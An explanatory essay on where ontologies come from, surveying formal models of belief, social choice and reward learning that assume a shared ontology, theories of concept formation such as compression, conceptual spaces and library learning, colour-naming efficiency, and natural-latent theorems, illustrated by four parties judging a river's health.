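# Where ontologies come from: how people and AI agents form, share and revise the concepts they reason with

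## What an ontology is, and which models assume everyone shares one

An ontology is the set of concepts, and relations between them, that an agent uses to state its beliefs and values. The agent may be a person, an organisation or an AI system. Different fields model a concept as a category that sorts things into members and non-members, as a latent variable (a quantity that an agent posits to explain its observations but does not observe), or as a logical predicate (an expression true of some things and false of others). "Trout", "upstream of" and "polluted" are all concepts. An agent's ontology limits what it can believe or want, though two agents with the same ontology may believe and want opposite things.

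Most formal theories of belief, value and agreement assume a single ontology. The parties can differ in evidence, probabilities or preferences, but they all share one description of the world. This assumption keeps the mathematics manageable and does little harm when the parties are betting on a coin. It does more harm when they come from different trades, or when one of them is a machine-learning system that formed its own categories from data.

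### Metaphysics, data standards and agents

In philosophy, ontology is the study of what there is. A philosopher who proposes an ontology tries to name the fundamental constituents of reality and the categories they fall into. Computer scientists borrowed the word for the more practical job of listing the categories a program has to handle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ontology and Information Systems*, they care less about whether those categories really exist or are human constructs. An agent's ontology doesn't imply that its categories exist in nature. A farmer who thinks in terms of weeds has that concept whether or not nature contains such a kind.

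The engineering sense comes from Tom Gruber, a computer scientist who worked on sharing knowledge between AI systems. Gruber (1993), in *A Translation Approach to Portable Ontology Specifications*, used "ontology" for a specification of the vocabulary in which programs represent a shared domain, consisting of definitions of classes, relations, functions and other objects. This is usually shortened to "a specification of a conceptualization", where the conceptualization consists of the objects and concepts that someone presumes to exist in some area and the relations among them. An ontology in this sense is a document that someone designs. Gruber (2007), in *Ontology*, likened it to an interface. A program that communicates through it must make statements consistent with its definitions, but need not store its own knowledge in those terms. Two programs can therefore comply with one engineering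 ontology while reasoning in different concepts, and those concepts are their ontologies in the sense that matters for this subject.

Later authors added the word "shared", so that an ontology became a formal, explicit specification of a shared conceptualization. *Rethinking meaning and ontologies from the perspective of ontological units* (Fabry, Barton and Ethier, 2025) points out that practical uses of ontologies assume a consensus between authors and users, but this consensus may not exist beforehand and developers may have to negotiate it. The paper also reviews attempts to define a conceptualization exactly. The earliest defines it as a set of objects plus a set of relations among them. The concept "trout" is then the set of all trout, so it changes every time a trout hatches. Nicola Guarino and colleagues fixed this by treating the concept as a function that takes any possible state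 of the world and returns the things that would be trout in it.

That tidier version demands too much of real minds. Fabry and colleagues report an objection from Fabian Neuhaus, who works on applied ontologies: a person may know that birches and aspens are different kinds of tree without being able to tell them apart. Such a person has two concepts but cannot say which trees fall under either. Learning to tell the trees apart would improve the concepts without changing which trees are birches. So an agent can have a concept partially, and a definition that requires the agent to classify every possible case describes an ideal.

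### Four accounts of a healthy river

Suppose a farmer, an angler, a regulator and an AI monitoring system all report on whether one river is healthy. The farmer's variables are the flow at the irrigation intake in July and August, the salt content of the water, and how often the lower field floods. The angler goes by the number and size of the trout, the clarity of the water and the insects that hatch in May. The regulator measures concentrations of dissolved oxygen, nitrate and phosphate, and uses thresholds on them to assign the river a legal class. The AI system compresses readings from forty sensors into twelve numbers that it has learned to use to predict the next day's readings. It reports "healthy" as long as those numbers stay in the region they occupied during a reference year. None of the twelve has a name, and some may not correspond to anything in the other three accounts.

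The parties can now disagree in at least three ways. First, they can disagree about a fact. The regulator says dissolved oxygen at the bridge is nine milligrams per litre, and the angler, who owns a cheap meter, says five. Both mean the same quantity at the same place, so they can settle it with a better meter.

The farmer calls the river healthy because August brought plenty of water, while the angler calls it unhealthy because the trout did not spawn. If they stop using the word "healthy" and talk about flow and trout, they may find that they agree on everything and were disagreeing only about a word. Experts can take a long time to notice this kind of disagreement, and they may not agree that they have found one. The economist John Harsanyi argued that the overall good is a sum of individual utilities, which he measured by people's choices under risk. Amartya Sen and John Weymark replied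 that utility in this sense might not be well-being, and that Harsanyi had therefore not defended utilitarianism. In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves answers that "well-being" was never precise enough to pick out one numerical scale among several, and calls the critique "a semantic storm in a teacup". The critique's proponents consider it substantive.

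A disagreement about a concept is different again. The AI system raises an alarm because its seventh number has drifted. The regulator can neither accept nor deny what the alarm amounts to, since no combination of oxygen, nitrate and phosphate expresses it. Dropping the disputed word does not help here, because the regulator has no other words to put in its place. What usually happens is worse than silence. The regulator takes the alarm to mean "a pollutant is above its threshold", checks the pollutants, finds them normal and files a false alarm. A difference of concept has passed for a difference of fact, and the regulator has closed the case on a claim that the AI system never made. (How far apart two ontologies can be before translation fails altogether is a question that Quine and Davidson made famous.)

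### Where standard models build in a common ontology

Bayesian updating is the simplest case. A Bayesian agent starts with a set of propositions, gives each a prior probability, and on learning E changes the probability of every proposition A to p(A and E) / p(E). *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) gives the example of two people who start by treating every possible bias of a coin as equally likely. One sees a toss come up heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3; the other sees tails and puts it at 1/3. When they tell each other these figures, both move to 1/2. Probability only shifts among possibilities that were there at the start. If the coin landed on its edge and neither person had a proposition about edges, they would have no p(E) and couldn't apply the formula.

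Under Aumann's theorem, if two people have the same prior and their probabilities for an event A are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal, even if they rest on quite different information. Common knowledge means that each person knows both probabilities, knows that the other knows them, and so on without end. The model has one set of states of the world. Each person divides that set into cells in their own way, and learns only which cell contains the true state. The proof uses P, the smallest set that contains the true state and is a union of whole cells for both people. Because the probabilities are common knowledge, person 1 gives A the same probability, q1, in each of their cells inside P. Summing over those cells gives p(A and P) = q1 × p(P), where p is the shared prior. The same sum for person 2 gives p(A and P) = q2 × p(P), so q1 = q2.

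The last step works only because A and P are the same sets of states for both people. Aumann did notice a related assumption, that each person knows how the other's information divides up the states. He argued that this adds no restriction, because a full description of a state already includes what each person learns in it. But that presupposes a single description that both people would consider full. He also conceded that people who respect each other's opinions often disagree strongly, and considered two explanations, unequal priors and systematic errors in calculating probabilities. Different concepts would be a third. When the farmer and the angler exchange probabilities that the river "will be healthy in August", they are giving probabilities for different events, so the theorem does not apply to them. Later models let the state space itself differ between agents.

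Social choice theory starts from a fixed list of alternatives. In *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), Arrow assumed that each individual has a definite ordering of all conceivable social states. He let people rank the states by any standard they liked, from their own income to the equality of everyone's, but he himself defined a state by how much of each commodity each person holds, how much labour each person does, and what goes into production and collective projects. His impossibility theorem, in its modern form, is that when there are three or more alternatives, no method of turning individual rankings into a social ranking can at once handle every combination of rankings, respect unanimous preferences, compare any two alternatives by looking only at how people rank those two, and avoid making one person a dictator. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's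 Theorem* (2014) presents this as a problem that arises only after somebody has fixed the alternatives and the people. Mongin and Pivato, in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty* (2018), read Arrow's individuals as being certain of the alternatives' description and agreeing on it. A plan described as "release two cubic metres per second in July" tells the farmer enough, but the angler needs to know whether the spawning beds stay under water, which the description leaves out.

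Harsanyi's aggregation theorem also assumes that everyone shares a set of outcomes, and it adds the assumption that they share probabilities. In Greaves's statement of it, there is a finite set of outcomes, each specific enough to settle everything that matters to anyone's well-being, and everyone ranks lotteries over that set. If the individual rankings and the overall ranking all obey the axioms of expected utility, and the overall ranking respects unanimity, then a sum of individual utilities represents the overall ranking. Mongin and Pivato explain that the theorem does not extend well to people who have different probabilities, even when they describe the outcomes alike. It is unlikely to extend any better to people who describe the outcomes differently. Harsanyi had a second argument, in which an impartial observer imagines having an equal chance of being each member of society, with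 that member's preferences. Mongin and Pivato object that some of what shapes another person's preferences may be inaccessible to the observer. For example, someone today can only partly succeed in seeing the world as Cleopatra did.

Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring goals from behaviour. Ng and Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), described it as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Engineers use it when the goal is hard to write down. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assumed that an expert, such as a driver, tries to maximise a weighted sum of known features of the situation. The reward of a state s is R(s) = θ · φ(s), where φ lists the features and θ their weights. The algorithm looks for θ using the features φ that the designer supplies.

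A person's behaviour, however, reflects the features that the person cares about. In *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2023) describe how a human can act on one set of features while the robot interprets the action as if it came from another. Suppose someone pushes a robot arm away from a laptop. According to *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the robot will understand the correction if it has a feature for distance to objects, but otherwise will attribute it to some wrong feature. The calculation gives no sign of the error. A more flexible formula for the reward does not fix this, because the choice of features limits which rewards a robot can learn, whether the formula is a weighted sum or a neural network (*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, 2022). Feeding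 in the raw observations avoids the choice in principle, but Bobu and colleagues judge that it would take a massive amount of varied data, which is a lot to ask of human teachers. The assumption persists in recent work. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) keeps the weighted sum, with features that people write by hand, that a system learns, or that a language model generates.

### Questions inside a framework and the choice of one

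These models leave out the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's distinction between internal and external questions. In *Empiricism, Semantics, and Ontology* (1950), Carnap observed that anyone who wants to talk about a new kind of entity has to introduce new expressions and rules for using them, which he called a linguistic framework. Internal questions are asked within a framework. In the everyday language of things, we answer "Is there a white piece of paper on my desk?" by looking, and in the language of numbers, we answer "Is there a prime number greater than a hundred?" by proof. External questions are about the framework as a whole, such as whether there really are things or numbers. Carnap held that these have no true or false answer. He imagined two philosophers disputing whether numbers are real, and could think of no evidence that both would regard as relevant.

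Whether to use the framework is then a practical decision, which Carnap would judge by how efficient, fruitful and simple the framework is for the purpose at hand. These qualities come in degrees, and facts bear on them. He wrote that ordinary observation strongly suggests using three spatial coordinates but does not force us to, and that four might be advisable if people reliably saw a ball leave a sealed box.

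For the river, "Is the oxygen above seven milligrams per litre?" is an internal question, and "Should we describe this river by its oxygen or by its trout?" is a choice of framework. Carnap's criterion is useful to any one of the four parties, but less useful to the four as a group, because they want the description for different purposes and each may have chosen well.

Quine rejected the distinction. According to Carnap, Quine saw no sharp boundary between accepting a language and accepting an assertion made in it. Quine has a point. Suppose the regulator adds an index of river insects to its categories because surveys showed that oxygen readings miss short spills. It has changed both its language and its beliefs about spills, and the two changes are hard to separate. Many philosophers have regarded Quine's criticism as decisive, though Bird (2003), in *Carnap's internal and external questions*,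 argues that it leaves Carnap's central points untouched. Philosophers also disagree about what a framework is. Broughton (2021), in *Carnapian frameworks*, discusses Matti Eklund's proposal that it is just a natural language such as English. On that reading, the farmer, the angler and the regulator share a framework but have three ontologies, so frameworks would be too coarse to tell their ontologies apart. However these disputes are settled, people can have reasons for choosing concepts, and those reasons differ from evidence for a claim already stated in them.

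Carnap said little about where the candidate frameworks come from, and the formal models start after someone has chosen one. Without a fixed ontology, there are three things to explain. The first is origin, which is how an agent comes to divide up its observations in one way when the same observations would permit many others. The second is sharing, which is when agents who learned separately will end up with matching concepts and, if they don't, how they can reach a match or work without one. The third is revision, which is what makes an agent add, split or abandon a concept, and what then happens to the beliefs and goals it had stated in the old ones. For example, a regulator that adopts the insect index still has to interpret twenty years of oxygen records and work under a law that mentions only oxygen.

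## How a single learner forms concepts

To hold a concept, a learner has to store a definition or an example, distinguish the concept from similar ones, and consider it whenever a new case comes up. The concept also saves effort, because one word can replace a long description and one rule can replace several. Most formal accounts of concept formation weigh the effort required against the effort saved, and they differ mainly in how they measure the two. Each account also assumes that something is fixed before learning starts, such as a basic vocabulary, a set of features or a list of needs. This may do no harm with only one learner, but there is little reason to expect two learners with different starting points to end up with the same concepts.

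### Naming a pattern

The simplest way to score a set of concepts is by length. Under the principle of minimum description length, the best concepts are those that minimize the combined length of their definitions and the data rewritten using them. The definitions and the rewritten data together are called a two-part code.

Suppose the regulator's field officer keeps a 30-symbol log of the river, using eight different symbols for rain, brown water, low oxygen, dead insects and so on. The run "rain, brown water, low oxygen, dead insects" occurs five times and takes up 20 of the 30 symbols. The officer names this run "flush". The definition takes five symbols (the name and the four symbols it stands for), the five occurrences take one symbol each, and the other ten symbols stay as they were, so the total falls to 20. Each symbol now takes about 3.17 bits instead of 3, because there are nine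 to choose from instead of eight, but the log still shrinks from 90 bits to about 63.

In general, a run of l symbols that occurs n times takes nl symbols without a name and l + 1 + n with one, so naming it saves (n − 1)(l − 1) − 2 symbols. Naming a run of four that occurs twice saves one symbol, while naming a run of two that occurs twice adds one. The learner therefore forms concepts only for patterns that are long or frequent enough to save symbols. But it can only combine the symbols it started with, so it can't get a symbol for trout by compressing the officer's log, which doesn't contain one.

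### Adding categories without limit

A learner that sorts things into categories must decide whether each new thing belongs to an existing category or a new one, usually without knowing how many categories it will need. The Chinese restaurant process gives a prior probability for each option. It is named after an imagined restaurant with endless tables, where arriving customers tend to join the fuller ones. After n things, the next one belongs to an existing category k with probability n_k/(n + a), where n_k is the number of things already in that category. It starts a new category with probability a/(n + a). The learner sets a beforehand.

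Suppose the angler has sorted ten insects into three kinds, with six, three and one members. If a = 1, the next insect belongs to these kinds with probabilities 6/11, 3/11 and 1/11, and to a new kind with probability 1/11. We can convert these probabilities into description lengths, because an efficient code uses −log₂ p bits for an event of probability p. Assigning the insect to the most common kind takes about 0.9 bits, and starting a new kind takes about 3.5.

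The angler then looks at the insect and multiplies each kind's probability by the probability that a member of that kind would look like this. Suppose the second probability is 0.01 for the largest kind, 0.02 for the middle one, 0.01 for the smallest and 0.2 for a kind not yet seen. The products are in the ratio 6 : 6 : 1 : 20, so a new kind is now the best guess, at about 61%, despite its low starting probability, because the insect fits the existing kinds poorly.

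The number of kinds can grow without limit, but it grows slowly. With a = 1, the angler should expect about three kinds after 10 insects, five after 100 and seven or eight after 1,000. With a = 10, the angler should expect about 24 after 100. Two anglers can therefore begin with quite different expectations about the same catch, one grouping insects into a few broad kinds and the other into many narrow ones, and only a large or very distinctive catch will make them agree. They must also have decided beforehand which features count towards fit, and the process puts each insect in exactly one category, so it cannot classify an insect as both a mayfly and a larva.

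### Regions around prototypes

In the classical theory, a learner stores a definition for each category, such as "unmarried man" for bachelor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* describes two problems with this theory. Philosophers have found very few definitions that survive counterexamples, and the theory doesn't explain typicality. People judge apples to be more typical fruit than plums and are quicker to say that an apple is a fruit, even though a definition of fruit applies equally to both.

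In prototype theory, the learner keeps a typical or average member of a category instead of a definition, and classifies new things by their similarity to it, so an eel takes longer to recognise as a fish than a trout does. Otsuka (2024) gives the simplest version of the mathematics in *What Machine Learning Tells Us About the Mathematical Structure of Concepts*. The learner scores each thing on n properties, and the distance between things a and b is the sum of w_i · |x_i(a) − x_i(b)|, where x_i(a) is a's score on property i and w_i is the weight of that property.

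The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors developed this picture into a theory of conceptual spaces. The dimensions of a space are qualities such as hue, brightness, size or temperature. A natural concept is a convex region of the space, which means that if two things fall under the concept, so does everything between them. One way to get such regions is to place a few prototypes in the space and assign every point to the nearest one. If distance is ordinary straight-line distance, the regions are always convex. Storing concepts this way takes little memory, because a few points fix every boundary. Convexity also rules out some silly concepts. Otsuka reports an old complaint that the classical theory allows the concept "red juicy food", which covers both cherries and raw meat. In a conceptual space, a concept that covers both must also cover whatever lies between them.

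Two people who use the same dimensions, prototypes and measurements can still classify a river differently if they weight the dimensions differently. Suppose we score rivers from 0 to 10 on oxygen and on trout, and the prototype of a healthy river is at (10, 8) and that of an unhealthy river is at (4, 2). A river at (9, 3) has plenty of oxygen and few trout. If both weights are 1, it lies at distance 6 from each prototype. If the regulator doubles the weight of oxygen, the distances become 7 from the healthy prototype and 11 from the unhealthy one, so the river counts as healthy. If the angler instead doubles the weight of trout, the distances become 11 and 7, and the river counts as unhealthy.

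Someone has to choose the dimensions before a learner can form concepts this way. According to Otsuka, getting relevant attributes out of human experts was one of the main obstacles in early AI research. Neural networks learn their own dimensions, for example by contrastive learning, which moves similar examples closer together and dissimilar ones further apart. This removes the need for a list of attributes, but someone must still decide beforehand which examples to pair as similar or dissimilar.

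### Inventing predicates and growing libraries

Regions suit qualities that vary by degree, but learners can more easily state relations such as "upstream of" as rules. In inductive logic programming, a learner receives facts and examples and looks for rules that connect them. It may introduce a predicate that appears in neither the facts nor the examples, which is called predicate invention.

Suppose water can pass from one stretch of river to the next through a channel or a ditch, and the learner has to define "x lies two steps above y". With only "channel" and "ditch", it needs four rules, one for each combination. Each rule has three expressions (a conclusion and two conditions), for a total of 12. The learner can instead invent a predicate p and define it with two rules of two expressions each, so that p(x, y) holds if either a channel or a ditch joins x to y. One more rule with three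 expressions then defines "two steps above", bringing the total to seven. If the learner must also define "three steps above", it needs eight more rules with 32 expressions without p, but only one more rule with four expressions if it uses p. A person would probably call p "flows into". The learner has no such name for it, and other invented predicates may not match any human word. The learner can build p only because its starting language has predicates for channels and ditches and permits rules of this form.

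Program libraries extend the same idea from rules to procedures. The best-known system is DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues introduced in 2021. As *Do Neurons Dream of Primitive Operators?* (2026) explains, DreamCoder looks for the library that minimises the combined length of the library and every program written with it, which is the two-part code of the officer's log. In each cycle, it searches for programs that solve its tasks using the current library, adds pieces shared by several solutions if they reduce the total length, and then trains a neural network to guide the next search. According to *From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation* (2025), the network trains on "replays" of tasks already solved and "dreams", which are new tasks made by combining library functions at random.

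Later systems search for common pieces differently. According to *Numerical Superoptimization for Library Learning* (2026), a tool called Stitch guarantees that the abstractions it finds are optimal, but it cannot use equations, so it would treat x + x and 2x as unrelated. Tools that do use equations depend less on how a program happens to be written. The paper's own system, GrowLibm, learns libraries for numerical code by generating candidate functions and selecting among them. *Synthesizing DSLs for Few-Shot Learning* (2025) makes a bigger change. DreamCoder compresses the solutions it has found, though a task may have other solutions that have more in common with the solutions to other tasks. The 2025 method searches directly for a library in which every task has a solution.

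All of this is hard computation. A longer helper (a reusable piece of program) saves more each time it applies, but it applies less often. Hernandez Cano, Zareski and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning*, prove that finding the single best helper is NP-complete even when every program is a flat list of symbols, so no known method is fast in all cases. Real learners have to take shortcuts, and two learners with the same data and starting vocabulary may end up with different libraries because they took different ones. (The theories of natural latents and condensation look for conditions under which separate learners do arrive at the same concepts.)

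Hernandez Cano and colleagues also question whether compressing the past is the right aim. They asked 60 people to build black-and-white patterns on a 10 × 10 grid from a few basic shapes and seven operations, such as adding, overlapping and reflecting. Participants could save any intermediate pattern as a helper for later tasks. Half of them had 14 targets, each extending an earlier one, so earlier targets were a good guide to later ones. The other half had 16 targets in groups of four. The targets in each group shared a hidden sub-pattern, but none was a convenient starting point for building another.

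Nearly everyone made helpers. Participants needed about four steps per pattern in the first experiment, compared with nearly nine using only the basic shapes, and the second experiment gave similar figures. In the first experiment, both people and a DreamCoder-style algorithm chose helpers that were about as good as possible for the whole series. In the second, people's helpers compressed the whole series better than the algorithm's. People's helpers were also better than those of GPT-5.2, run at low reasoning effort, in both experiments. The researchers conclude that people choose concepts for the tasks they expect. That seems right, but the researchers pooled the helpers and kept the most popular, so the finding describes a group's tendency. They also did not model how people forecast the tasks. If the researchers are right, two people with identical experience could still form different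 concepts because they expect different tasks.

### Colour words as compression

The information bottleneck puts the trade-off in terms of communication. Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution*, used it to explain why languages divide up colours as they do. A speaker has only an approximate colour in mind, so her meaning m is a probability distribution over similar colours. She picks a word w with probability q(w|m), and the listener infers from it which colours she probably meant.

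Let M stand for the speaker's meaning, W for the word and U for the colour itself. The complexity of the vocabulary is I(M;W), the number of bits that the word carries about the meaning. If there are four equally likely meanings, a single word for all of them carries no information, two words that cover two meanings each carry one bit, and four separate words carry two. Accuracy is I(W;U), the number of bits that the word carries about the colour. The best vocabulary is the one that minimises

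I(M;W) − β · I(W;U),

where β sets the value of accuracy relative to complexity. The word depends on the colour only through the speaker's meaning, so accuracy can never exceed complexity. If β is 1 or less, therefore, no vocabulary does better than a single word for everything. As β grows without limit, every distinguishable meaning gets its own word. Between these extremes lies a curve of optimal vocabularies, each as accurate as its complexity allows.

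To see where real languages fall, Zaslavsky and colleagues took the World Color Survey, in which native speakers of 110 languages from non-industrialised societies named 330 coloured chips, and added data for English. They placed the chips in CIELAB, a three-dimensional colour space in which distance roughly tracks how different two colours look to people. They used the naming data to estimate how often speakers need to talk about each colour, averaged the estimates into one set of needs for all languages, and tested the model on languages they had left out of the estimate.

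All the languages came close to the curve. Their average shortfall was 0.18, compared with 0.70 under an earlier measure of efficiency that counts colour terms. The best-fitting β averaged 1.03, so accuracy counted for only slightly more than simplicity. To check whether almost any sensible vocabulary would do well on this test, Zaslavsky and colleagues made 39 false versions of each language by shifting its colour names around the hue circle, and 93% of the languages did better than all of their false versions. The shortfall was still only 0.24 when they assumed that speakers need every colour equally often, so the result doesn't depend much on estimating needs from the names themselves.

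The theory improves on the older measure mainly where the boundaries between categories are blurred. The two did about equally well at predicting the most popular name for each chip. For the full distribution of answers, including chips on which speakers disagree, the theory's error was 0.18 and the older measure's was 0.47. In the theory, new categories appear at definite points as β rises and are weak at first. Agarabi and Dyimini, two languages in the survey, each have six main colour categories, but blue is clear in Dyimini and still weak in Agarabi, as the theory predicts for languages just after blue appears. The theory is wrong about yellow. It predicts that yellow emerges first, but the simplest vocabularies in the survey have black, white and red but no dominant yellow.

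Researchers have since applied the method to pronouns, demonstratives and tense, as *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) recounts. Each application requires a space of meanings and a set of needs. For colour, the space comes from decades of research on vision. *On the Optimality of Kinship Naming* (2025) points out that it is unclear how to represent a speaker's cognitive limits in the same way for family relations. The model also assumes that speaker and listener already share the words, and it leaves other theories to explain how new signals are invented.

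### Different needs, different concepts

Changing a learner's needs can change which concepts are best, even if the world and the learner's senses stay the same. Suppose a river can have a drought, a flood or a spill, but only two words are available. A farmer reports droughts and floods 45% of the time each, and spills 10%. Using one word for both drought and flood would lose an average of 0.9 bits of information per report, while grouping spills with either would lose only 0.38, so the farmer keeps drought and flood apart. An angler reports droughts and spills 45% of the time each, and floods 10%. By the same calculation, the angler keeps drought and spill apart and groups floods with one of them.

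Showing that needs shape real vocabularies is harder, because perception can produce similar patterns. Gibson and colleagues had found that languages are more precise about warm colours than cool ones, and that the objects people talk about tend to be warm-coloured. They took this as evidence that need drives naming. Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Color naming reflects both perceptual structure and communicative need*, tested the claim by grouping colours purely by how similar they look. The resulting artificial vocabularies also favoured warm colours, so the asymmetry alone doesn't prove that need drives naming. But when they calculated which needs would best suit each set of vocabularies, the results for the real and artificial ones differed, so something besides perception had shaped the real ones.

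In *What we talk about when we talk about colors*, Twomey, Roberts and colleagues (2021) dropped the assumption that speakers of all languages have the same need to refer to each colour. They inferred separate needs for each of 130 languages from the colours that speakers picked as the best example of each term. On average, the inferred need for the most needed colours, such as bright yellows and reds, was 36 times that for the least needed, which included browns and blue-green pastels. Needs also varied between languages, partly with geography and local plant and animal life. Including these needs improved the model's predictions of which colours each term covers, data that the researchers had not used to fit it. The researchers did not count how often speakers mention each colour. They inferred needs by assuming that vocabularies are efficient, so their results cannot also be strong evidence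 of that efficiency.

Researchers can set an artificial learner's needs directly. In *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021) had one neural network send a word to another, which used it to tell a target colour from a distractor. When the distractor could be close in colour to the target, the networks tended to develop more complex vocabularies. The overall trend was significant (P = 0.004), though no two levels of difficulty differed significantly. The vocabularies lay near the optimal curve, but more complex ones would have scored higher. In the hardest version, the most successful pair chose correctly about 95% of the time with a vocabulary of 2.5 bits, whereas a perfect score required about 5.4 bits. Nothing in the training penalised complexity. The researchers attribute this simplicity to the use of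 discrete words, because networks that could send more continuous messages developed more complex systems.

Large language models show a similar leaning. Imel and Zaslavsky (2025), in *Evolution and Compression in LLMs*, gave four models random systems of made-up colour words and used each round of answers as examples for the next, which gradually brings out a learner's own preferences. All four moved towards efficient systems, though the prompts never mentioned that the items were colours. Gemini 2.0 covered the range of complexity found in human languages, and the other three settled on simple systems. In a separate test with English colour words, the best models came close to English usage when they received colours as the red, green and blue values that screens use. Every model struggled with the same colours in CIELAB coordinates, which are closer to human perception.

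## When separate learners must arrive at the same concepts

Two learners with different concepts can make exactly the same predictions, in which case collecting more data can't resolve the difference. Philosophers have argued since the 1960s about whether such learners could translate each other's concepts. More recent theorems give conditions under which they always can.

### Quine and Davidson on translation

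In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine imagined a linguist who learns an unknown language only by watching how its speakers behave. A rabbit runs past and someone says "gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit", but the speaker might mean an undetached part of a rabbit, or a brief stage in a rabbit's life. Pointing can't settle which, because a rabbit's parts and stages are present whenever the rabbit is. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but would first have to translate "the same as", and an unusual translation of that phrase can make up for an unusual translation of "gavagai". Quine's thesis of the indeterminacy of translation is that several translation manuals could fit everything the speakers are disposed to say and still conflict with each other, and that no fact would make one of them the correct one. He held a related view about science, that two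 theories can imply the same observations but posit different unobserved things.

Davidson argued in "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme" (1974) that two sets of concepts can differ only so much. People who think radically different conceptual schemes are possible usually say that each scheme fits experience in its own way. Davidson replied that fitting all possible evidence just means being true. A completely alien scheme would therefore be a language whose sentences are mostly true but which we could not translate. He thought this made no sense, because our best account of truth relies on translation. It explains what makes "Schnee ist weiß" true by giving a sentence of our own, "snow is white".

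Davidson's argument against partial failure is different, and starts from the premise that to interpret someone at all, we have to assume they are right about most things. When they say something odd, we can attribute it to an odd belief or to an odd meaning, and often nothing determines which is right. In the same way, the regulator who hears an alarm from the AI monitoring system can take it as a mistake about pollutants or as a correct report of something else.

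Thomas Nagel objected in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that Davidson ties what is true to what we could understand. Nagel imagined people whose minds never develop past the age of nine. They could never grasp general relativity, and other minds might likewise understand things that we never could. It is hard to see why this should be impossible. But even if Davidson is right, his argument doesn't settle particular cases, because two parties who can translate most of each other's sentences may still be unable to translate the sentence that matters.

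### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turn the problem into a question about probability. Two agents, Alice and Bob, both observe X1 and X2, which might be readings from two river gauges. They agree on the probability of every combination of readings, but each explains the readings with their own latent variable. The question is when Alice can be sure, whatever latent Bob uses, that hers is a function of his, meaning that anyone who knows the value of his can work out the value of hers.

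The answer depends on two properties. A latent L *mediates* between X1 and X2 if it accounts for everything they have in common, so that they are independent given L:

P(X1, X2 | L) = P(X1 | L) × P(X2 | L).

For example, the bias of a die mediates between its rolls. A latent R is *redundant* if you can work it out from either observable alone, so that R = f1(X1) = f2(X2) for some functions f1 and f2. The colour of a bicycle is roughly redundant across small patches of a photograph of it, because you can tell the colour from any one patch. A *natural latent* has both properties. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is at least approximately a natural latent for two well-separated portions of the gas. You can work out the temperature from either portion, and once you know the temperature, the detailed state of one portion gives you no further information about the other.

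The main theorem is that any mediator determines any redundant variable. Suppose L mediates and R is redundant, and fix a value of L. X1 and X2 are then independent, so f1(X1) and f2(X2) are independent too. But both equal R, so R is independent of itself, which is possible only if it has a single value. Since this holds for every value of L, R is a function of L.

Alice therefore has her guarantee if her latent is natural. Her latent is then redundant, and Bob's must mediate because it explains how the two readings are related, so Bob's determines hers.

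The converse is also true. Suppose Alice's latent mediates and is a function of every latent that Bob could use. Bob could use X1 as his latent, because once he knows X1, learning it again tells him nothing more about X2. He could use X2 for the same reason. So Alice's latent must be a function of X1 and also a function of X2, which makes it redundant. Because it also mediates, it is natural. Without the assumption that her latent mediates, Alice could choose a constant, which is a function of every latent but explains none of the dependence between X1 and X2.

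The guarantee is that Bob can recover Alice's latent from his own. Alice may be unable to recover Bob's, because his may include distinctions that hers lacks. If both latents are natural, each is a function of the other, and the two agents have the same concept under different names. A natural latent therefore contains the least information that any mediator can contain and the most that any redundant variable can.

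The theorem doesn't refute Quine's point that "a rabbit is here" and "an undetached rabbit part is here" differ in meaning. The two sentences are true in exactly the same situations, so each is a function of the other and the theorem counts them as one concept. Someone who wants to predict or influence what a speaker does may not care about the difference in meaning.

### An exact case and an inexact one

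Suppose each gauge sends two bits an hour. The first bit shows whether a dam upstream is releasing water and is always the same at both gauges. The second shows whether leaves are blocking that gauge's filter. Then X1 = (S, A) and X2 = (S, B), where S is the release bit and A and B are the filter bits. Let all three be independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1.

S is a natural latent. It is redundant because it is the first bit of either message, and it mediates because only the two unrelated filters remain once S is known. Every explanation that Bob could use must contain S, though perhaps not in a convenient form. For example, he might store two bits, one for whether S and A differ and one for A. Neither bit alone gives any information about the release, but together they determine it. So "Alice's latent is a function of Bob's" means only that Bob's model contains the information. Bob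 may have no word for it, and the function may be hard to find.

Now suppose that each gauge sends a single bit, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and that the two bits agree 90% of the time. Each bit has an entropy of one bit, and knowing the other reduces this to about 0.47, so they share about 0.53 bits of information. They have no exact natural latent. If f1(X1) and f2(X2) are always equal, then f1(0) = f2(0) and f1(1) = f2(1), because the gauges sometimes agree. They also sometimes disagree, so f1(0) = f2(1), and all four values are the same. The only redundant variable is therefore a constant, which cannot mediate between correlated bits.

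In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen (2026) calculate the errors of two fallback options available for any pair of observables. A constant is perfectly redundant but leaves unexplained all the information the observables share, here 0.53 bits. A copy of X1 mediates perfectly, but someone who sees only X2 still has 0.47 bits of uncertainty about it. Neither is much use for a variable that contains only one bit. If Alice copies X1 and Bob copies X2, they agree about every prediction, yet their concepts give different answers one time in ten. A better option may still exist when both fallbacks are poor. In the dam example, each has an error of a full bit, even though S is exact.

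Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that most interesting cases lie between these two, and their theorem allows for this. If X1 and X2 still share ε_med bits of information given the mediator, and each observable alone leaves at most ε_red bits of uncertainty about the redundant variable, then the mediator leaves at most ε_med + 2ε_red bits of uncertainty about that variable.

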